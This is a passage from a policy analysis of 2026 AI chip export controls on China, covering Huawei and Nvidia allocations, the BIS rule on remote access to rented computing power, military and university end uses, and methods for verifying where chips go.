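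An import approval is also worth a lot of money. Suppose an approved company can buy an eight-chip server for $300,000, the unofficial price of a year earlier, while others have to pay $900,000. An approval for 10,000 chips covers 1,250 servers, so it would save the company $750 million at those prices. The actual saving would be lower, because 10,000 extra chips would push the unofficial price down. But even a fraction of it gives Chinese companies a strong reason to lobby the NDRC, or to buy domestic chips they don't need in the hope of pleasing it. Krueger described similar waste in import licensing half a century ago.

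### How Huawei divides its chips

Companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips can turn to Chinese ones, but those are scarce too. The most detailed account of who gets them is a transcript of a private meeting in May 2026 between investors and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. It leaked online in July, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that it is genuine.

In the copy published on the Chinese financial site Gelonghui, Liang puts DeepSeek's allocation at about 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. He thinks the big internet companies may be getting well over 100,000. He explains that the chips aren't cheap and that those companies need them more.

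Liang also mentions 200,000 Huawei chips. Tom's Hardware reports this as the number he wanted, but in the Gelonghui copy it is his estimate of what DeepSeek would need to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. The figures show how far DeepSeek was from training at that scale. They aren't evidence that Huawei cut a large order to 8% of its size, because Liang doesn't describe asking for 200,000 chips. Even a favoured customer would have struggled to get that many, since they would be more than a quarter of the roughly 750,000 that Tom's Hardware gives as Huawei's capacity for the year.

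DeepSeek's allocation was still substantial next to China's ration of H200s. Liang estimates that four Ascend 950s can do the work of one GB300. At that rate, DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascend 950s equal 4,000 GB300s, or about 14,000 H200s by TPP. That is more than either ByteDance or Tencent had received on the mainland by August, though the comparison assumes that DeepSeek can train as well on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's.

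DeepSeek plans to use more domestic chips, including Huawei's, for AI training. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026), Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the last quarter of 2026 or early in 2027. The newspaper also relays a mainland media estimate that a model of the size DeepSeek was then training would need about 30,000 Ascend 950s, nearly twice DeepSeek's reported allocation.

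Huawei has reasons to supply DeepSeek even if other customers would pay more. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek buys the chips mainly to help Huawei improve the software around them. Better software would make the chips more useful to every other customer. A manufacturer in this position may therefore allocate some of its scarce chips to a skilled developer as an investment.

Huawei's choice of customers could affect who gets Nvidia's chips. If China made import approval depend on buying domestic chips, a company that Huawei turned away might not qualify for H200s, even though it would need them more than a company with plenty of Huawei chips.

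### How Nvidia and its distributors choose

Nvidia can choose not to supply a customer that both governments have approved. By December 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, far more than Nvidia had in stock. The US rule gave American orders priority but let Nvidia decide which Chinese orders to fill. Approved customers could also buy through distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn, so the distributors also had some choice over whom to supply.

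News reports name the companies that got chips but don't explain how Nvidia or its distributors ranked them. A supplier would normally favour large, regular customers with data centres ready for the chips. Officials in both countries approved many of the same companies, so the list of recipients doesn't show how much of the selection was Nvidia's. Nvidia probably had little need to choose once China limited imports, because permissions were scarce and H200s were piling up in Hong Kong.

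Nvidia's clearest use of its own discretion was to stop shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told analysts about the halt on 17 November but gave no reason, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Politics may have influenced Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s to China more than China's reluctance to accept them or demand for newer chips. Nvidia announced the decision a day after the US government restricted rentals to Chinese companies and about a week after Huang, the leading advocate of selling to China, lost his job. It announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, noted that China had already largely refused to accept the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping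 Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), so Nvidia didn't give up much by stopping. But it had still sold $2.4 billion worth in three months. Demand for newer chips doesn't fully explain the decision either, since Nvidia had already made hundreds of thousands of H200s.

The halt most hurts companies still waiting for the NDRC's approval. They can no longer get H200s from Nvidia, whatever licence they have, though they could still try AMD, which has separate US licences. ByteDance and Tencent can keep using the chips they already have.

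A US licence doesn't oblige Nvidia to sell to anyone, and strong demand elsewhere means it loses little revenue by refusing. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on rented computing power could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of orders for newer chips. If she is right, Nvidia can drop a whole group of customers and sell the same factory output to others, which would be much harder for a chip maker without a backlog.

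Nvidia also influences access through the products it offers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US export limits, according to CNA. The orders are worth more than $35 billion at list prices, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October. If Nvidia fills them and China lets the cards in, the three companies will have received far more Nvidia processors this way than through H200 licences.

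## Renting computing power from data centres abroad

By August 2026, ByteDance had received only about 10,000 H200s on the Chinese mainland. But it had also reportedly planned to rent about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Those B200s would have more than eight times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H200s, and slightly more TPP than the 75,000 Nvidia chips the US government had approved for ByteDance.

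Remote access means using chips over a network without owning or holding them. US controls mostly restricted where chips could go and who could own them, so a company that could not lawfully own or import the chips could still rent computing power from a data centre abroad.

### Why ByteDance could rent chips it couldn't buy

Under the plan, Aolani would receive Nvidia's chips, probably already built into servers by another company, and hold them in Malaysia. ByteDance would send its programs and data over a network and receive the results the same way. No chip would enter China, so neither the US licence requirement for shipments to China nor the Chinese government's import limits would apply. The sale to Aolani was the only step that clearly counted as an export, and until November 2026 the chips generally needed no US licence to go to Malaysia.

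In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for chips sent to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rule covered chips for a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, for example. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS didn't say whether chips were also "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on them. BIS's general advice that supplying computing capacity isn't an export suggested that they weren't, and most of the industry seems to have read the rules that way.

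Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, and National Law Review attributes much of this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. Import figures alone can't confirm that, since they would also include smuggled chips and chips for American tenants. But companies had a strong incentive to serve Chinese customers this way, because renting out a chip from Johor, Malaysia, apparently carried no risk of punishment, unlike smuggling it into China.

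BIS now claims that some of these rentals were unlawful. In the introduction to its November 2026 rule, it says the 2023 wording already applied when a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

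If the 36,000 chips in the Aolani plan filled the whole data centre, ByteDance would be the primary user, and BIS would now say that whoever exported them needed a licence. If Aolani had another 40,000 B200s there for other customers, ByteDance's share would be below half and the older rule wouldn't apply, even though ByteDance would be using the same number of chips.

### The limit on rented computing power

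The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds a test based on quantity. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company from Macau or Country Group D:5. The threshold is 12 million aggregate TPP. The licence requirement applies anywhere outside the United States, and exporters can't use licence exceptions to avoid it.

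For Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, this is a small number. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2,250 teraflops on dense 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a TPP of 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. One customer can therefore rent

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 333$$

An exporter can send up to 333 B200s before it needs a licence. For the faster B300, which National Law Review puts at 54,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the limit is 222 chips. The Aolani plan came to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the licensing threshold.

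WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary buyer import more than twice as much each year without a licence. The comparison is inexact because the old allowance limited what a buyer could receive in a year, while the new threshold limits the computing power available to a tenant at any one time. A Chinese company that rents 333 B200s for a year gets 2.9 million chip-hours without a licence. If it rents 3,000 for a week, it gets only about 500,000 chip-hours, but the exporter needs a licence.

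It is unclear whether the limit of 12 million TPP applies to each Chinese tenant separately or to all of them combined. Katten describes a limit on what a data centre provides to a single company, whereas Morrison Foerster uses the plural "companies". If three unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 200 B200s in the same data centre, each has 7.2 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they have 21.6 million, which is over it. A cautious operator will count them together until BIS clarifies the rule.

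The count also includes "linked data centers", which are separate sites, connected physically or digitally, that share resources and balance their work to operate as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could keep the count down by putting each batch of 333 chips in a different building.

A tenant can still spread its work among unconnected operators. ByteDance would need 109 separate sites to rent 36,000 B200s this way, which would be expensive and inconvenient, and it would struggle to train one large model across them. Running a finished model is easier to divide, because each site can hold its own copies and serve its own users. The threshold therefore hinders large training runs more than inference. If ByteDance connected the sites with its own software, they might count as "linked", but the operators might not know.

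The quantity test and BIS's reading of the older rule catch different arrangements. The table applies both to a single Chinese tenant.

| Arrangement | TPP available to the tenant | Over 12 million? | Over half of the data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 500 B200s at one site | 10.8 million | No | Yes |
| 400 of 4,000 B200s at one site | 14.4 million | Yes | No |
| 300 of 1,000 B200s at each of two unlinked sites | 10.8 million per site | No | No |
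| The same two sites, linked | 21.6 million | Yes | No |

The first row is surprising because a small operator could stay well under the new threshold and still, according to BIS, have received its chips in breach of the 2023 rule.

A rental that crosses the threshold can still be legal if BIS grants a licence. BIS will review these applications case by case, but its January 2026 rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to put their own chips in a third country. ByteDance would therefore have a better chance of approval if it rented chips from Aolani than if it owned the same chips in the same building. This difference may be deliberate, since an independent operator can cut off a tenant and report what it sees, though this reason does not appear in the official text.

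### Finding out who the tenant is

Like the older chip controls, the new one treats ByteDance's foreign subsidiaries as Chinese. The customer checks go further by requiring a data centre to find out whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control its customers. The chip supplier has to collect that information. BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review.

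An AI developer based in Singapore might have no parent company, but a largest shareholder who lives in Shanghai and owns 40%. The data centre must look for that shareholding. What it should do next is less clear, because a 40% owner may control the company without being its parent. Holland & Knight think BIS may be stretching the idea of an ultimate parent to include control. A data centre with plenty of other customers may just refuse the sale.

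The rule covers tenants with no Chinese owners if they train models for a Chinese company, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that it may also cover those that only provide models to one. Read broadly, this could include a Singapore developer that trains a model for its own purposes on 500 B200s and then sells access to a bank in Shanghai, even though the bank rented no chips.

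When a sale doesn't need a licence, the supplier must still warn the recipient that a later change of use might require one. The supplier must also keep records of the data centre's checks, according to National Law Review. These rules make it harder for an exporter to claim that it never asked, but they do much less to expose a tenant that lies. A front company with respectable owners could rent the chips and pass the computing time on, and the data centre's records would look normal. The checks should work well against ByteDance, because it can't hide its identity.

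### Existing tenants and the five new countries

Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. BIS's ordinary licensing process can take 90 days or more, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That should worry a company that plans to keep buying Nvidia's chips. Being barred from future purchases matters much less to a company that has already installed all the chips it wants, and not at all to a shell company. WilmerHale notes that BIS hasn't identified which prohibition these licences would lift, so an operator can't easily tell what it would be violating by continuing without one.

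The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of what the chips are for. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

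The exception for American-owned recipients helps American cloud companies get chips, though their suppliers must report to BIS every month. It doesn't let the companies rent those chips to anyone they like. WilmerHale points out that the threshold for Chinese tenants has no exception for American operators. Microsoft could receive 1,000 B200s in Malaysia without a licence but still need one to rent 400 of them to ByteDance.

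Of the two licence requirements, the country requirement favours some owners over others but does not cover tenants. The threshold applies to every foreign data centre and is aimed at the tenant. If an American operator and a Malaysian one would have accepted the same customers, the country requirement mainly moves business from the Malaysian operator to the American one. It can improve security if the American operator is less likely to let chips be smuggled out of the building, which is the risk BIS cites.

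### The exemption for recommendation systems

A Chinese company can exceed the threshold without a licence if it uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". This is one of the few cases in which the US government distinguishes between uses of rented computing power. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. Software that suggests products in an online shop or picks the next video on a social media site qualifies. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify, so a shopping chatbot that writes its own answers would presumably need a licence.

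In the earlier example of three applicants, this exemption is for A, the online shop, whose work causes no external harm. It is also very valuable to ByteDance, whose main products depend on recommendations. If ByteDance used all 36,000 of Aolani's B200s to choose videos, the threshold wouldn't apply, though someone would have to file a report with BIS. But the exemption is part of the new control, so it may not protect Aolani's suppliers from BIS's claim that the 2023 rule covers any data centre where a Chinese company is the main user.

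BIS justifies the exemption by arguing that recommendation systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as other AI. That is reasonable if the threat is a model that helps design weapons, but BIS also lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers it wants to prevent. Recommendation systems determine which posts millions of people see, so a government worried about propaganda might care more about them than about another chatbot.

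The larger problem is checking what the chips are used for, since B200s that rank videos in the morning can train a language model in the afternoon. The exporter reports the arrangement to BIS but has to rely on the data centre for information about use, and a data centre that rents out whole machines may not see which programs run on them. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight mention no inspection of the computing work itself in their accounts of the exemption.

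Even a careful inspector might miss work that exceeded the ordinary threshold, because ByteDance could do it with 334 chips, less than 1% of a site with 36,000 B200s. If the recommendation work left the chips idle a quarter of the time, the spare hours would be equivalent to 9,000 chips running continuously, or 27 times the threshold. Using those hours for language models would break the requirement that the system be used exclusively for recommendations, but ByteDance would be tempted to do so because it would already have paid for them.

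BIS could compare the number of chips a company rents with the size of its business. A shop with a million customers would struggle to justify 36,000 B200s. This would work less well for ByteDance, which has an enormous audience and could always claim to be building a better recommendation model. Technical checks on what the chips compute might help more, if operators agreed to them.

ByteDance could also benefit from the exemption without cheating. Suppose it runs recommendations on 10,000 H200s in China. It could move that work to rented chips in Malaysia, report it truthfully and use the freed H200s to train frontier language models. Even a perfect inspection of the Malaysian data centre wouldn't reveal this, because the change of use would happen in China.

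### Objections to the rule

Law firms that advise the industry have raised some of the strongest objections so far. The most basic is that BIS may lack the legal power to do all of this, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it control goods, software and technology, and computing time isn't clearly any of these.

The government replies that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls" and stops companies from getting around them. This argument is fairly convincing for sales of new chips, because BIS already restricts exports according to how the buyer will use them, and the rule only adds another forbidden use.

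It is weaker when the chips are already in the data centre. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips have the same owner and haven't moved. Aolani could therefore "transfer" its B200s by signing a contract with ByteDance and giving it a password. A court might accept that the definition covers a change of use, but operators outside the United States would understandably object to needing American permission for one.

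BIS's position is harder to defend because it had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to technology that foreign adversaries use through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). It hasn't become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

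BIS asked Congress for this power, which is odd if it already had it. This doesn't prove that the rule is unlawful, because an agency can support a bill just to remove doubt. But the request, like BIS's earlier advice, undermines the stronger claim that companies should have known since 2023 that some rentals needed a licence, because BIS was asking for a new law while those companies were signing contracts.

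Operators also object to the work involved. Holland & Knight expects a significant burden for chip designers, data centres and cloud providers, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. BIS says the threshold prevents the use of computing power at a level suitable for "training or running" advanced models. That argument makes sense for training, since more chips allow a larger model or a faster run, but it is less convincing for running models, because a single server with eight chips can run many capable ones. The threshold limits how many people a Chinese company can serve from one data centre, but it doesn't stop the company from running such a model there.

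BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. The rule is already in force, so operators will have to apply for licences or turn customers away before any changes are made.

### Who gains and loses tenants

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has reportedly had a lease cancelled. The rule should lead to cancellations like this one, but Moonshot may have found the same computing power elsewhere. Existing tenants can stay until the transition ends in February, so most of the effects probably won't show up before then.

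Malaysia was already tightening its own supervision. Shortly before BIS released the rule, the country's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Regulators can compare the two figures. A site with 8,000 H200s should draw roughly 10 megawatts when all of them are running, so if it draws only 5, half the chips may be idle or gone. But the disclosures won't identify tenants, because a site uses about as much electricity whether it rents all its chips to ByteDance or to a local university.

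Data-centre companies in South-East Asia that have no American parent and depend on large Chinese customers are likely to lose out. They need one licence to keep those customers and another to receive new chips. American cloud companies in the same countries also have to turn away large Chinese customers who don't have a licence, but they can get new chips more easily, which should help them win customers from outside China.

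The Chinese tenants may move to data centres in the United States. The rule doesn't cover chips installed there because they have never been exported, according to National Law Review. Under this rule, ByteDance could rent 36,000 B200s in Texas without anyone needing a licence. US authorities could inspect a site in Texas more easily than one in Johor, and they could order it to stop. But they might not notice a reason to act, because nobody would have to apply to BIS.

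Nvidia has a backlog of orders to fill, but a Malaysian operator with a half-empty data centre may have to cut its prices to attract new tenants. If a local hospital or an American developer moves in and ByteDance can't find replacement capacity, the rule will have changed what the chips are used for, whereas ByteDance will only have switched providers if it runs the same training job in Texas.

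## What recipients do with the chips

Researchers have little evidence about end use, which makes it hard to tell whether a new buyer or tenant changes what the chips do. They mostly work from tenders, company statements and officials' claims. A tender shows what a buyer wanted, and a contract award shows which supplier it chose, but neither proves that the chips arrived or shows what they were used for.

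Researchers haven't even identified the owners of all frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to an owning company but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Knowing the owner also reveals little about how the chips are used when the owner is a cloud company with thousands of customers.

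| Use | Main evidence | Biggest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training on Nvidia chips, running models on Chinese ones | Unnamed source, company statements | How companies divide their chips |
| Training a large model on H20s | Official claim, disputed by a company statement | Training records |
| Commercial services | Company announcements | Which chips run them |
| Military work on Nvidia chips | Tenders, contract awards, patents | Delivery and scale |
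| Military and police use of Chinese models | Tenders, official claim | Whether the systems entered service |
| University research | Contract awards | The project behind each purchase |

### Training models and running them

Chinese developers keep their Nvidia chips for training and increasingly use domestic chips for inference, according to an unnamed source quoted by the Financial Times and cited by Tom's Hardware. This is consistent with DeepSeek's failed attempts to train a model on Huawei's chips and with some companies' stated plans. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to using more domestic chips for inference. In May 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, suggested that the company could use other compliant chips for some smaller models (Sun, 2025).

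Lau was describing an option, and companies under pressure to buy Chinese chips have a reason to promise that they will. McFaul and Bresnick also mention reports that the developer Zhipu trains language models on Huawei chips, which is a counterexample. The division is probably a real tendency, but nobody outside the companies can say how many chips are on each side.

A licence that allowed only inference would not keep a chip out of frontier development. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* points out that developers now use inference to make new models. Existing models generate synthetic training data, and in reinforcement learning a model produces many answers so that the training process can reward the better ones. A company could generate those answers on Huawei chips and update the model on H200s.

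The evidence on commercial services is plentiful but hard to connect to any licence. Tencent released Hunyuan 2.0 in December 2025 and built it into its Yuanbao and ima products, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0, its next-generation AI model* (2025). It also sells access to the model through its cloud business. The model has 406 billion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, which reduces the computing needed for each answer. None of this shows which chips run the model. If Tencent received another 10,000 H200s, it could use them for Yuanbao, its next model or a cloud customer.

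### The Tencent dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, its weaker chip for China, mainly for inference. In a July letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2025) claimed that Tencent had "reportedly" used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024. The committee thought this had almost certainly required one or more clusters of over 200 petaflops, which it equated to about 4,550 H20s. US rules count clusters of that size as supercomputers and apply separate controls to them.

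The committee's estimate of the cluster's size is weaker than its wording suggests. Half as many chips could do the same training in roughly twice the time, so one can't infer from the model alone how many chips Tencent used at once. The basic claim is technically plausible, since training on H20s would work, though it would be slow or need a lot of them. An H100 can be 3.3 to 6.69 times faster than an H20 on common AI number formats, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

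Tencent's earlier account involved a different chip, the H800. Deng reports in *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions* that Lau told investors the company had enough H800s to develop Hunyuan, and that Tencent had been the first to order the chip. Lau had a reason to sound confident, because new US restrictions had just threatened Tencent's supply. He was also talking about Hunyuan in general, not one later version of it. Tencent could have done most of the training on H800s and some later stage on H20s, which would make both accounts partly right. The evidence consists of a second-hand official claim and a general company statement, so the H20 account remains unproven without a training log to settle the matter.

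The House Select Committee on China has given two accounts of the chips behind DeepSeek's R1 model. Its *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) called H20s instrumental to R1. Six months later, its chairman, John Moolenaar, cited Nvidia records about optimising R1 for H800s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). DeepSeek may have used both. The H800 account has better support because it comes from Nvidia's documents, although the public knows them only through Moolenaar's letter.

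### Military buyers

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, publishes many of its tenders. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a chip model. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The A800 appears in another 70 from the year or so when Nvidia could legally sell it in China, so the total includes lawful requests.

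Some tenders also describe the intended work. In January 2024, a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force asked for A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with two Chinese language models. The Decoder's *China's military uses domestic AI models like Deepseek and Alibaba's Qwen* reports that Reuters journalists found 35 patent filings referring to Nvidia hardware. Patent filings are better evidence than tenders are that researchers had worked with the chips, or at least planned to.

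Contract awards are stronger evidence of a purchase. Chinese law requires procurement agencies to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they sign. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. In January, its cybersecurity school had rented two servers with eight H200s each to fine-tune models and do reinforcement learning. The seven-month contracts cost about 441,000 yuan each, roughly what the university later paid per chip. The two chips it bought were for its management school, so a purchase by a blacklisted university isn't necessarily for military work.

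The tenders are weaker evidence of what the PLA received. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records in WireScreen's study don't show whether controlled chips reached the military. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies Nvidia lists as partners had won bids to supply military-linked or blacklisted buyers, though not every deal involved Nvidia products. This investigation also used WireScreen's database, so it isn't an independent check on the first study.

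Nvidia's main reply is that the tenders request far fewer chips than advanced AI systems need. Its spokesman told the New York Times that such systems usually need at least 100,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, a spokesperson calls it "silly" to think that the PLA would rely on a few dozen second-hand chips. Bloomberg found at least seven military-linked universities looking for H200s but no sign that any wanted large numbers.

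This is good reason to doubt that the PLA is secretly training its own frontier model on Nvidia chips, but it does little to address concerns about the uses described in the tenders. Sixteen H100s are enough to run and adapt a mid-sized language model, and even fewer are useful for password cracking. Some orders were also larger than a few dozen chips. WireScreen's study includes a contract of about $55 million for a 474-node cluster at the National University of Defense Technology. At the common figure of eight accelerators per node, that would be about 3,800 chips, though nodes can hold fewer or none.

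Nvidia also argues that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, told Reuters (2025) that the PLA was making more use of contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters couldn't confirm the shift but did find PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips. But a US congressional commission concluded in November 2026 that the PLA was still seeking Nvidia's best chips and that Chinese manufacturers lagged behind (UA.News, *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because a military can get by with one chip while wanting a better one. If so, denying the PLA Nvidia chips makes its work slower or more expensive but doesn't stop it.

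### Military use of civilian models

The PLA can benefit from chips it never receives. McFaul and Bresnick describe tenders for systems built on DeepSeek's models to translate documents, analyse flight paths and control groups of unmanned vehicles. One unit wanted a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions, and another tender was for propaganda and "psychological attack". In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found similar interest in procurement documents and also examined the police. Local governments have adopted DeepSeek's models too, but many lack the computing power to expand their use quickly, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. More chips could lead to better public services, more surveillance or both.

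In a January 2026 letter, Moolenaar claimed that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models that China's military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). In the same letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) conceded that there had been no public indication that DeepSeek was a military contractor, and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary commercial partner. A licensing officer could therefore have vetted DeepSeek thoroughly and approved it as a civilian company, and China's military could still have used its models.

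The example with three applicants left out the possibility that B, the frontier developer, could keep every chip in its own building but publish its model's weights for anyone to download. C, the military-linked buyer, would then get the model without paying B. The penalty for reselling chips would not apply, because B wouldn't have resold any. An official who compares A with B should therefore count what C might do with B's models as part of B's external harm.

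McFaul and Bresnick conclude that limiting chips for China's civilian developers would also hold back the PLA. They reason that private companies make China's best models and the PLA uses them, so slower progress at the companies would mean weaker military systems. The conclusion depends on how much the military's tasks need the newest models. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to use models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters that were already public, and later export decisions cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

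Open models also need less computing power to deploy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that this makes China's gains from AI in manufacturing increasingly independent of the best chips. Controls on training could succeed without affecting those gains. The same reasoning applies to military tasks that a small, older model can do well enough.

### University research

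Universities without an obvious military role buy restricted chips in small numbers. Shenzhen University paid 769,800 yuan for three H100s in September 2026, according to Reuters. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) examines 54 records of Tsinghua University acquiring A100s, H100s and other Nvidia chips over seven months.

Such records rarely give enough detail to separate harmless from dangerous research. The stated purposes in the Reuters investigation include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and simulations of structures and fluids. An engineer could run such simulations for a bridge or a missile. Researchers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a safety project and a weapons project could have nearly identical contracts. An official who wanted to favour safety research would need to see the research plan and, later, the results.

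### Whether the recipient predicts safety

Chinese developers, Gulf companies and American cloud companies are hard to rank by safety because they control different things. A developer such as DeepSeek decides how to test its models and whether to release the weights. Gulf companies such as G42 and Humain control the data centers, but a tenant such as OpenAI or xAI decides how to test the models it trains there. An American cloud company may have either role, depending on whether it uses the chips itself or rents them out.

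The clearest evidence about Chinese developers concerns their release of model weights. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone can adapt, and the PLA tenders show some of the consequences. The House Select Committee, an openly critical source, also accuses DeepSeek of sending Americans' data through infrastructure tied to a Chinese military company and of shaping its answers to suit Chinese censors. These accusations are serious, but they concern privacy and censorship and don't establish whether DeepSeek tests if its models can help with weapons or how well it protects unreleased models.

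The evidence on the Gulf is mostly about what companies intend to do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that G42 is developing an "assurance framework" to make the use of its computing power more transparent. American cloud companies have a more established practice to build on, because providers already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers such records usable for oversight today. They can help a provider notice a suspicious customer, but they don't test whether the customer's model is safe.

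A fair comparison would put each company's models through the same tests and each data centre through the same security audit. Even then, a difference between companies would not measure the effect of giving chips to one instead of another. For example, American cloud companies may have better security because they sell to the US government, and they would have it even without an export licence for Malaysia.

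The effect also depends on what the losing applicant does next. Choosing the safer of the two frontier developers in the earlier example reduces external harm from 4 to 1, but only if the loser gets no chips at all. If the loser has a two-thirds chance of renting equivalent computing power elsewhere, the expected reduction is

$$3 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = 1$$

The companies' safety records would be the same in both cases, but the choice between them would matter only a third as much. A licence condition could sometimes reduce harm more than a change of recipient. If the less safe developer had to match the other's safety measures before receiving the chips, and someone could verify that it had, the harm might fall to 1 whichever company got them.

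### Checking location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald examine ten ways to verify compliance that they think could be in place within about a year. They rate each by how hard it would be to evade, based on their own judgement rather than tests.

| Method | Checks | Rating | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Location | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Location | High | Staged equipment and false labels |
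| Fixed video cameras | Location | Medium | AI-generated video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Staged or faked video |
| Random requests to return chips | Location | High | Replicas or swapped serial numbers |
| Signal-delay measurement | Location | High | Compromised servers, or chips not yet installed |
| Detailed customer checks | User | Medium | Hidden ownership |
| Audits of those checks | User | Medium | Exporters that leave customers out |
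| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | A front company with a plausible business |
| Audits of computing power supplied | Use | Medium | Work split among several providers |

All three methods with a high rating check location. The simplest to understand is the random return request. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If a fraction *f* of the owner's chips is missing and BIS asks for *n* of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is

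$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1% of a recipient's chips are missing, asking to see 300 chosen at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 10% are missing, 30 chips are enough for about the same chance. Data centres already remove faulty chips, so occasional requests to bring some to an embassy for inspection shouldn't disrupt them much. However, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would first need a register of who owns which chips, and the embassy would need staff who can recognise a fake.

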